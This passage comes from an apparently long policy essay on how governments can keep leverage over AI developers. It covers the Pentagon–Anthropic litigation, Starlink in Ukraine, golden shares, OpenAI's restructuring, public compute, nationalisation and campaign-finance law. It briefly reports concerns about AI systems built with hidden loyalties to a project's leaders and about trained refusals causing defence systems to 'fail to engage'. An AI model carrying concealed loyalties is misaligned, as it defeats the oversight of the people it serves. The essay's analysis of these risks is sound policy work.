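| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What Anthropic lost | Contracts involving national security systems | All use of its products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
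| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth announced the bans. In the memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of hidden "backdoors", but the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a model the Pentagon was using. Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

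Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that motive is irrelevant under this law.

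The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term rather than to its public advocacy on AI safety, since the Pentagon had kept seeking its business through years of that advocacy. They thought it was enough that Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards.

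The different wording of the laws explains how one designation could be unlawful and the other lawful, but not why the courts disagreed about the motive or about what Anthropic could do. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The D.C. Circuit said that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so a defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing up versions of Claude. In one incident the government cited in California, the refusals came from the commercial version, which a public health agency was using, not the version built for national security work.

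### A private veto or a punishment for speech

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected governments should decide how to use their armed forces, within limits set by legislatures and courts. If a supplier adds its own limits, its managers gain a veto that no voter gave them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The argument is strong because it holds whether or not the supplier's aims are good. Another company could use the same kind of clause to stop competition authorities from using the company's model to investigate the company.

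However, Anthropic had stated its limits in advance and offered to leave. A buyer with alternatives can refuse such terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The danger of a private veto is greater if a supplier changes its terms after the government has come to depend on it, or if all capable suppliers insist on the same limits.

Anthropic's supporters argue that the government did more than choose another supplier. It tried to cut the company off from private customers and partners, and its own memo gave the company's public statements as a reason. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could cover a software company merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

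The argument about private vetoes justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic agreed the Pentagon could do, but not forbidding an airline with a military contract from using Claude to answer its passengers. The ban that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower, and it has a plausible purpose if trained refusals could affect a weapon system that contains Claude. But Congress wrote the law with sabotage in mind, and *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's own account of the threat. On the majority's reading, officials could use the law against almost any supplier that argues with them.

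### The dispute in November 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, preferably with all its judges sitting. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

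The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but the wider boycott has no legal force. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude in weapons development, but RedState, which broadly welcomed the September ruling, lists this among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

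Anthropic did not give in to the threat of losing government business. It told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it had plenty of other customers and went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. In the earlier model's terms, it had a very good outside option. A smaller developer that earned most of its money from defence would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

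The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, while the government was defending the designations in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

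### Ukraine's dependence on Starlink

The Pentagon could read Anthropic's limits in a contract before signing, but Ukraine discovered the limits on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, during a war. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink for communications and for guiding drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to provide coverage there. Elon Musk confirmed that he refused, and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore without exploding. Isaacson first wrote that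 Musk had switched the coverage off, but later corrected this to say that there had been no coverage near Crimea to begin with.

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. People familiar with the order said Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least 100 terminals lost service, and troops trying to surround Russian forces lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Crimean case is better documented because Musk confirmed the refusal.

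Musk was deciding how far another country could carry a military operation, and although he may have had good reasons to fear escalation, neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him. Ukraine also had little contractual protection, because much of its early equipment and service came from donations. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. Such a contract can specify where the service must work and how much notice the supplier must give before suspending it, although a court may be too slow to enforce those terms during a battle.

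Other companies cannot easily replace SpaceX. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate that its share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from below 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. In the United States it reached 94%, even though NASA had tried to preserve competition. The company used 72% of its 2025 launches for its own Starlink satellites. Frequent launches lowered its costs, which let it add more satellites and earn more to spend on rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments hesitate to restrain such a company because they fear falling behind foreign rivals.

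SpaceX now has similar power over part of the AI supply. Musk said in November that he would end Anthropic's computing contracts if he thought the company was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. A government that uses Claude may therefore depend on the judgement of a compute owner with which it has no contract for that service.

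### What shareholders can block

An ordinary share carries a vote on matters such as electing directors and approving a merger. A holder of 10% can rarely block anything alone, though other investors may follow its lead. A golden share is a small holding, often a single share, with special rights such as a veto over specified decisions. A board seat gives its holder information and one vote among several. Directors normally have a legal duty to the company, so a state-appointed director cannot simply follow the state's orders.

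| State's holding | Main rights | What the state can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 10% of ordinary shares | Any dividends, and votes it has mostly promised to cast with the board | Almost nothing |
| US Steel, one golden share | Veto over listed decisions, and the right to appoint a director | Plant closures within set periods, moving the headquarters, investment cuts and other listed steps |
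| ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, 1% | One of three board seats | Nothing by ordinary vote, but the state has other powers over the company |

The American government bought its stake in Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the chipmaker in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also gave up its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. The government exchanged enforceable conditions for shares that gave it little control. Its influence over Intel came mostly from other powers. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

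The golden share in US Steel gives the government much more control, although it pays no dividend. The government demanded it in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected and brought up the golden share, The Wall Street Journal reported. The company's charter names Trump personally as the person who exercises the rights while he is president, which blurs the difference between answering to public authority and answering to one politician. After his presidency, the rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

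A golden share in an AI developer could require the company to get the government's consent before moving abroad, selling its model weights or cutting off a public service. These are some of the decisions that most affect a government's dependence on a company. But a veto covers only the decisions that its drafters thought to list, and a government cannot use it to make a company do something the company has not proposed.

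China's government often takes a stake of about 1% in a technology company's domestic subsidiary. A state-backed fund acquired such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and appointed a director. In 2023, a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A director can learn of a company's plans and object before the company carries them out. It is hard to tell how much influence the shares add, because Chinese regulators can already suspend the companies' services. The same stake would give a government less control over a company in a country with independent courts.

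### Public stakes in AI companies

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving American sovereign funds 5% of their shares (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At Anthropic's November valuation, 5% of that company alone would be worth almost $100 billion. The public would share in the profits from AI, which could matter a great deal if those profits came at the expense of wages. But 5% would give the government almost no control unless the shares carried special rights.

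Support for public shareholdings crosses party lines. After the Intel deal, Trump said he wanted more like it, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, backed it mainly because he thought taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they subsidise. Ordinary shares are much better suited to earning the public a return than to controlling a company.

A government that owns shares in the companies it regulates has a conflict of interest. Suppose its public fund holds 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, and suspending a dangerous model would cut the company's value by a tenth. The suspension would cost the fund $10 billion. Officials might still order it, but the treasury and anyone who expected money from the fund would have a reason to object. The British government had a similar problem when it took a share of the East India Company's revenue.

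Governments already profit from the companies they regulate, through tax. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so if a company became less profitable, the treasury would often lose more in tax than on a 5% shareholding. However, the tax also applies to the company's competitors, while shares in selected companies give the government a reason to favour those companies. Altman's idea would reduce favouritism among the leading developers by including them all, but the government would still gain by protecting them from newcomers and from free open-weight models.

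Officials can feel this pressure even without a public stake. When Michael criticised Anthropic on television the day after its stock market debut, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon complained about the timing because the shares were falling. If millions of citizens received dividends from AI companies, many more people would object to strict regulation.

A legislature could reduce the state's conflict of interest by giving the shares to an independent fund, barring the fund's managers from contact with AI regulators, and requiring the fund to invest across the whole economy. The fund could also hold non-voting shares and leave any golden share to an official who is not responsible for the returns. These measures would have less effect on the legislature itself, which would still want the money.

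### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

States can also influence a company through its legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later put its business into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. OpenAI also had a deadline, because its investor SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion funding round if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

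OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed it to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The renamed nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which gives it far more control than a stake of that size normally would.

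The attorneys general also attached conditions on safety. A committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. It also promised to stay in California, which weakens any threat to relocate.

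These conditions apply to decisions inside the company that a government customer would rarely see. But when they took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general required only two Foundation directors to be off that board within a year. The Foundation also has much the same conflict of interest as a government shareholder, because its wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, which could lose value if a release were halted. The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to address this, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a director had considered money.

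The conditions barely address OpenAI's political leverage, such as its lobbying or the terms on which it serves governments. Other states could not easily impose similar conditions on other developers. The attorneys general could impose these because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to change its form, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta have always been businesses.

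## Public computing capacity, several suppliers and nationalisation

A government that can manage without a particular AI company has less to fear from that company. The government can keep a second supplier ready, build its own computing capacity, or take control of AI development itself. The least expensive option requires some extra testing and training, and the most expensive costs trillions of dollars.

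### Keeping a second supplier ready

In the 1970s the US Air Force's newest fighters depended on Pratt & Whitney engines, and officials thought the company was slow to fix the engines' faults. In 1979 the Air Force began paying General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it gave General Electric three-quarters of the orders for 1985, and Pratt & Whitney offered better warranties to keep the rest.

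Adding a second AI supplier should take less time, because several companies already sell capable models. A former employee of a frontier laboratory, jhallard, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the lead among them can change within weeks. An agency therefore gives up little by using two of them.

A contract with a second supplier does not guarantee a working substitute. The Pentagon had agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, but Claude was the only one of these companies' models in use on its classified networks when its dispute with Anthropic began. By late February xAI had reportedly agreed to classified work on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*), but the Pentagon still got six months to phase Claude out.

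Switching models is slow. Staff write instructions and software to suit one model's behaviour, and another model may fail on different tasks, so the agency has to test everything again. Each model needs its own security approval. The agency's records may sit in one company's cloud, in a format that other systems cannot easily read. Even with two suppliers, an agency can find that both depend on the same third company. For example, an agency that used both Claude and Google's models would depend on two developers that rent compute from SpaceX.

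An agency can reduce these problems by giving the second supplier a share of the real work, perhaps a fifth, and regularly practising a full switch. Its contracts can require open data formats, several months' notice before a service ends, and help moving to another supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable rights for the government to use the AI it buys. Such a right is of little use if the model runs only on the supplier's servers. The supplier could leave a copy of the weights with a trusted third party, which would release it to the government if the supplier broke the contract. The government would still need chips to run the model.

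A ready substitute could give an agency leverage within months, though only against a supplier acting alone.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

A public supplier can help when private companies all want similar terms. The usual American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that grew out of a dispute over who should own a dam.

During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and two factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make nitrates for explosives. In 1921 the car manufacturer Henry Ford offered to lease the dam and to buy the factories, which had cost more than $80 million, for $5 million. According to Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, he promised cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs, and the public was so enthusiastic that land prices jumped. The House accepted the offer in 1924, but Senator George Norris led the opposition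 in the Senate, and Ford withdrew.

Two presidents vetoed Norris's bills for public operation before Franklin Roosevelt signed the TVA into law in 1933. Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a "yardstick" for private prices. The TVA charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that, while the national average was about 5.5 cents. Nearby private companies cut their prices and sold more electricity as a result.

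The companies complained, with some justification, that the yardstick was unfair because the TVA borrowed cheaply, paid less tax, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. Even so, this imperfect yardstick gave officials evidence about costs from a source other than the companies they regulated. For a fairer comparison, a public AI service would need accounts that included its full costs.

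The TVA itself became powerful. In 1939 it and local public utilities bought out the main private electricity company in Tennessee, which left most customers there with no private alternative. In 1959 Congress stopped the TVA from expanding much beyond the area it already served.

### Public compute today

Existing public systems are tiny compared with private companies' chip fleets. The table compares four of them with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It counts each chip in the two planned projects as 2.5 H100s.

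| Public or partly public system | Chips | Share of OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, a European system in Germany | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Solstice, planned by the US Department of Energy with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 | 14% |
| Seven planned EU "gigafactories" | About 700,000 | 101% |

The gigafactories would be much larger than anything Europe's public sector has now, but by the time they open, OpenAI will be using far more compute than they provide. The gigafactories' budget of about €30 billion is roughly what Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together invest in two weeks. Private investors are supposed to provide most of the money, so the agreements will have to give the EU the right to use the chips.

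Other programmes rely even more on companies. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on public supercomputers and on capacity that companies donate. India's government subsidises the rental of more than 38,000 chips that private providers own. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that the government may also take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI. These programmes make compute cheaper for researchers and start-ups, but its owners could still withdraw it.

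Governments can gain leverage without matching OpenAI's computing capacity, because running a model takes far fewer chips than developing one. Suppose 500,000 officials use AI, a tenth of them have a request running at the busiest moment, and one chip can handle 20 requests at once. The government would need 2,500 chips. If every official had an AI agent working all day, it would need 25,000, about as many as the JUPITER supercomputer has.

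Those chips could run an open-weight model. The best of these are only a few months behind those of the leading companies, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). A ministry that lost its supplier could keep processing benefits and answering letters with a slightly older model. It would be worse off in cyber defence, where a few months can matter a lot.

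This fallback makes a government's threat to drop a supplier more believable, and it could be ready within a year or two if the government can get chips and power. A public service could also publish what it costs to run a model, so that private prices can be compared with it. Those figures would reveal less about the cost of developing a frontier model. The government would also still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for new chips.

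### The legal routes to government control

Nationalisation usually means the state takes ownership of a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will instead increase its control over AI companies in stages. The government would first demand information, then attach conditions to training and release, and later direct some of the companies' capacity to defence work. It would consider a formal takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

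The president's main existing tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Officials routinely use it to put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. The president can also use it to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and to compel companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein cites the former judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

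It is unclear whether the Act could force a company to make something new. The government could argue that Claude without its contractual limits is the same product on different terms. A version retrained to remove its refusals would look more like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they do not supply.

The government might get round that problem by controlling compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that it could use the Act to direct so much compute to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shares and offices but lose much of their importance. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Act was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use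 in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026).

A president who seized a company without authorisation from Congress would probably lose in court. In 1952 Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure, even though the Defense Production Act was already in force.

### Compensation, staff and skills

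Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. Reason (2026) raised this objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take half of the largest AI companies. At its November valuation, Anthropic alone would cost almost $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Companies would also contest smaller losses. Lawfare reports that xAI has already argued that a California law requiring it to disclose information about its training data took its property without compensation. A court refused to block the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

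If AI companies collapsed financially, the government could take them over much more cheaply. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail. The companies' research would move into something like the national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run their data centres. The US government acquired 61% of General Motors in a 2009 rescue, and had lost more than $10 billion on it by the time it sold its last shares four years later. Anthropic's successful stock market debut makes nationalisation of this kind look unlikely for now.

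The government could probably keep the hardware in the country, but it would also need the staff. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company would struggle to move its chips abroad against the government's wishes, although individuals could leave with their own money. Employees could also quit, since California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich.

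jhallard describes how a takeover might go wrong. The state gets the current model, which falls behind within months. It then forces the company to remove the next model's refusals, and a few senior safety researchers resign. Others work less hard, investors and customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment by someone who used to belong to the workforce it describes as irreplaceable. But Meta's experience supports part of it, since jhallard notes that the company hired top researchers at enormous cost and still had not caught up by early 2026.

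China's behaviour is also some evidence that staff matter. Beijing could take over a laboratory much more easily than Washington could. But the Cairo Review finds that Beijing mostly steers private developers through filings, procurement and access to compute, because a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers it needs.

Automation may weaken this obstacle. According to jhallard, a laboratory that depends on 200 researchers can fall apart under pressure, whereas one run by 15 executives with automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. That would make nationalisation more practical, but also more dangerous because fewer people could refuse an unlawful order.

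### An allied partnership with first call on chips

A joint project could avoid some of these problems by leaving companies in private hands. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading AI and chip companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help fund.

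The partnership would commit in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a large cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, the partners would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Private developers could join, build on its models or train smaller ones. Licensed companies and public agencies in each member country could adapt the models and sell access.

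Companies would have a reason to cooperate because they could still profit. Allies would bring money, electricity and the companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML and TSMC. The allies could threaten to build a rival project, but Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection. The US government would therefore probably make the final decisions and only consult its allies.

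Belfield ranks this plan above a private or purely national project for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. It could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the multinational F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overruns. The pilot project would also have to wait for chips that nobody had yet reserved, so it would give governments little leverage for several years. A full partnership could later deny the newest chips to a developer that disobeyed, which would give governments much more leverage than a second supplier does.

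### Whether one project would be more dangerous

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the main objection to centralisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task. A single Western AGI project would have more computing power and talent than any one company has now, and no Western competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders could more easily build hidden loyalties into its AI systems.

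Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best systems widely. Without competitors, a single project could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else weaker by comparison. The project would probably also work closely with the White House, so the president and the developer would be less able to check each other. Forethought concludes that this would make a coup easier.

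Supporters reply that private frontier development is already concentrated. Belfield argues that only four or five companies and their partners can work at the frontier, and that rising costs could reduce that number without any government plan. Voters cannot remove those companies' managers. A partnership would need public debate in several countries, and allies or companies that objected could withdraw. Supporters also expect a single project to have better security and less reason to rush.

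The project's designers could add further protections. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board with legal power to block the training of new models, internal auditors, and a protected way for staff to dissent. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it doubts such rules would be enough, because a government could repeal them or the project could ignore them once it was powerful. When several companies compete, customers can leave one that mistreats them even if the rules change.

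Forethought thinks centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but is very uncertain. The objection to centralisation seems stronger than the reply. Moving from four or five developers to one would leave the government with no alternative, so ministers would depend on the project as heavily as they might now depend on a company. An ally's right to leave would also be weaker if the project kept the models and chips. Belfield's limited pilot avoids most of this danger as long as private developers can still buy comparable chips, because it would give governments another option without removing the existing ones.

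### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer to nationalise. Their access to frontier AI depends on foreign companies and the governments that control those companies, as the order against Fable 5 showed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that a developer's financial failure could interrupt their services. A country that relied on two American suppliers could still lose both through a single decision by the US government.

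A modest public data centre running open-weight models gives such a country some protection, because nobody can recall weights it has already downloaded. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have gone further by developing public models. Switzerland's Apertus, released in 2025, used up to about 4,000 chips on a national supercomputer. It is much weaker than the best commercial models, but its developers published the weights, training data and methods, so officials elsewhere can inspect and adapt it. Small countries can also share the cost of computing capacity, as European governments do with the JUPITER supercomputer. New chips may still need an American export licence, so a country that waits for a crisis before buying them may not get them in time.

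A country can also set conditions on access to its market. This works well for the EU because its AI rules carry large fines and few companies would give up its customers. Smaller markets have less leverage, and how much they have depends on what a company would lose by leaving. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta evidently valued news at less than it would have had to pay, and removed it from Facebook and Instagram there.

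A small country therefore has a more realistic chance of getting conditions that a supplier can easily meet. *The Invisible Charter* proposes that countries without their own frontier developers seek a share of compute, information about how models behave, and guarantees that they can move to another system. Several countries could demand the same terms for leaving a supplier, so that the company would lose more by refusing. A few countries also have something the AI industry needs, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines, Canada's cheap electricity or the Gulf states' capital. They can ask for guaranteed service in return, preferably before they sign the export deal, power contract or investment.

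## Separating business power from elections and office

A company that dislikes the conditions on its licence, chips or contracts can try to replace the politicians who set them. Safety rules do little to prevent this, because a developer whose models pass every test can still spend millions of dollars on an election. The United States has tried since 1907 to keep business wealth from becoming political power, but its courts now protect most election spending.

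### Two early bans on company money

In 1905 a New York investigation revealed that large insurance companies had secretly given money to Republican campaigns, including Theodore Roosevelt's. Congress responded with the Tillman Act of 1907, which barred companies from contributing to federal election campaigns. The act set up no agency to enforce the ban, and companies could evade it by paying executives bonuses to donate. In 1947 Congress extended the ban to independent spending, such as a company's own advertisements for a candidate.

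The ban on direct contributions from companies to candidates is still in force. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2003, and it would probably survive another challenge, because such contributions can work like bribes.

Since 1940 Congress has also barred federal contractors from making political contributions while they negotiate or carry out a contract. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the rule for individual contractors in 2015. The rule protects suppliers as well as the public, since an official who awards contracts could otherwise press bidders for donations. It matters for AI because the government buys from most frontier developers. But the rule covers only the company that holds the contract, so the company's executives can still give unlimited amounts of their own money to independent groups.

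### Breaking up the power companies

In 1932 eight holding companies controlled 73% of the privately owned American electricity industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and an investor who arranged holding companies in layers could control a large business with little money. Someone who owned half of a company that owned half of another, which owned half of a utility, could control the utility with an eighth of its capital. Some groups had six or more layers, and state regulators could not trace the money across state lines.

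The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made utility holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Utility Holding Company Act* explains that they also had to simplify their structure and limit themselves to a geographically connected system. The Act's text, in Justia's *2004 U.S. Code*, barred registered companies from contributing, directly or indirectly, to any party or any candidate for federal, state or local office. Their lobbyists could still approach Congress, but had to report their pay and expenses every month.

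The industry fought the bill with one of the most expensive lobbying campaigns of the century. Letters and telegrams poured into Congress, and in July 1935 the House removed the clause that would break up the companies. A Senate committee under Hugo Black then found that one company, Associated Gas & Electric, had spent more than $700,000 on the campaign. The company was responsible for an estimated 250,000 telegrams sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them. The scandal helped Roosevelt's supporters pass the bill with a version of the clause restored. Black's committee also used aggressive methods, including demanding private telegrams in bulk, and critics still cite it as an example of government abuse.

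Most of the companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in 1938. The Court upheld the break-up rules in 1946. By 1948 the companies had sold about $12 billion of assets, and the number of subsidiaries they controlled had fallen from 1,983 to 303. The largest group of litigants, led by Electric Bond and Share, did not finish its break-up until 1961.

After decades of industry lobbying, Congress repealed the Act in 2005, largely because it considered the rules outdated and unnecessary, according to Laham and Renaud (2005). The repeal took effect in February 2006, ending the Act's ban on political contributions. Utilities in states with looser laws could then give to state candidates.

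In a later case in Ohio, the utility holding company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid millions of dollars to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state House, who pushed through a law that subsidised the company's nuclear plants. A jury convicted Householder in 2023. Bribery was already a crime, so the old Act might not have stopped the scheme, but it would have made the payments suspect even without proof of a bargain.

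Congress could probably impose a similar break-up on compute owners, since the rulings of 1938 and 1946 still stand. It could also ban their contributions to candidates, but it could not stop them from running their own political advertisements.

### Why a bank cannot own a supermarket

American law also separates banking from commerce. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which Congress extended in 1970, a company that controls a bank generally cannot own a manufacturer or a retailer. In 1999 Congress let banks combine with insurers and securities firms but kept them apart from other businesses.

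The main concern is favouritism. A bank owned by a steelmaker, for example, could lend to its parent on easy terms and refuse credit to the parent's competitors. Separation also keeps one owner from combining a bank's power over borrowers with the political influence of a large industrial employer. The rule has exceptions, notably for a type of state-chartered bank found mostly in Utah. Walmart applied to open one in 2005 and withdrew its application in 2007 after fierce opposition.

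Compute owners that build models have much the same conflict of interest, and Jayapal's charters would apply the same remedy. Courts usually accept structural separation because it restricts ownership rather than speech. Owners forced to sell could demand compensation if the law gave them too little time to get a fair price. The rule would not directly reduce political spending, and a company left with only data centres could still be very rich.

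### What *Citizens United* changed

Since 1976 the Supreme Court has allowed limits on contributions to candidates but not on independent spending by individuals. In *Citizens United* (2010) it ruled that companies may also spend independently without limit. The majority held that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, as Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* explains.

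Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow* that the government could not limit donations to groups that only spend independently of candidates. The ruling created the super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot contribute to candidates. The Supreme Court has never reviewed that decision, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025). Outside groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 federal elections, almost 12 times as much as in 2008, according to OpenSecrets figures in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026).

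Maine is testing *SpeechNow* with a $5,000 annual cap on donations to super PACs, which its voters approved in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine rejected the cap, relying on the Supreme Court's view that a group's independence breaks the link between donor and candidate. An appeals court heard the case in July, according to *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026). The cap's supporters reasonably argue that a donation to a super PAC can be part of a corrupt bargain even if the group's advertisements are independent. But other federal courts have consistently rejected such caps, so the supporters need the Supreme Court to disagree with those rulings.

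That looks unlikely. On 30 June 2026 the Court struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates. WVPE's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that a party could now serve as "the candidate's checking account". Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* says the majority held that only the exchange of money for political favours can justify a limit, not access or "undue influence". Most of the leverage an AI company could gain from election spending would involve no such exchange.

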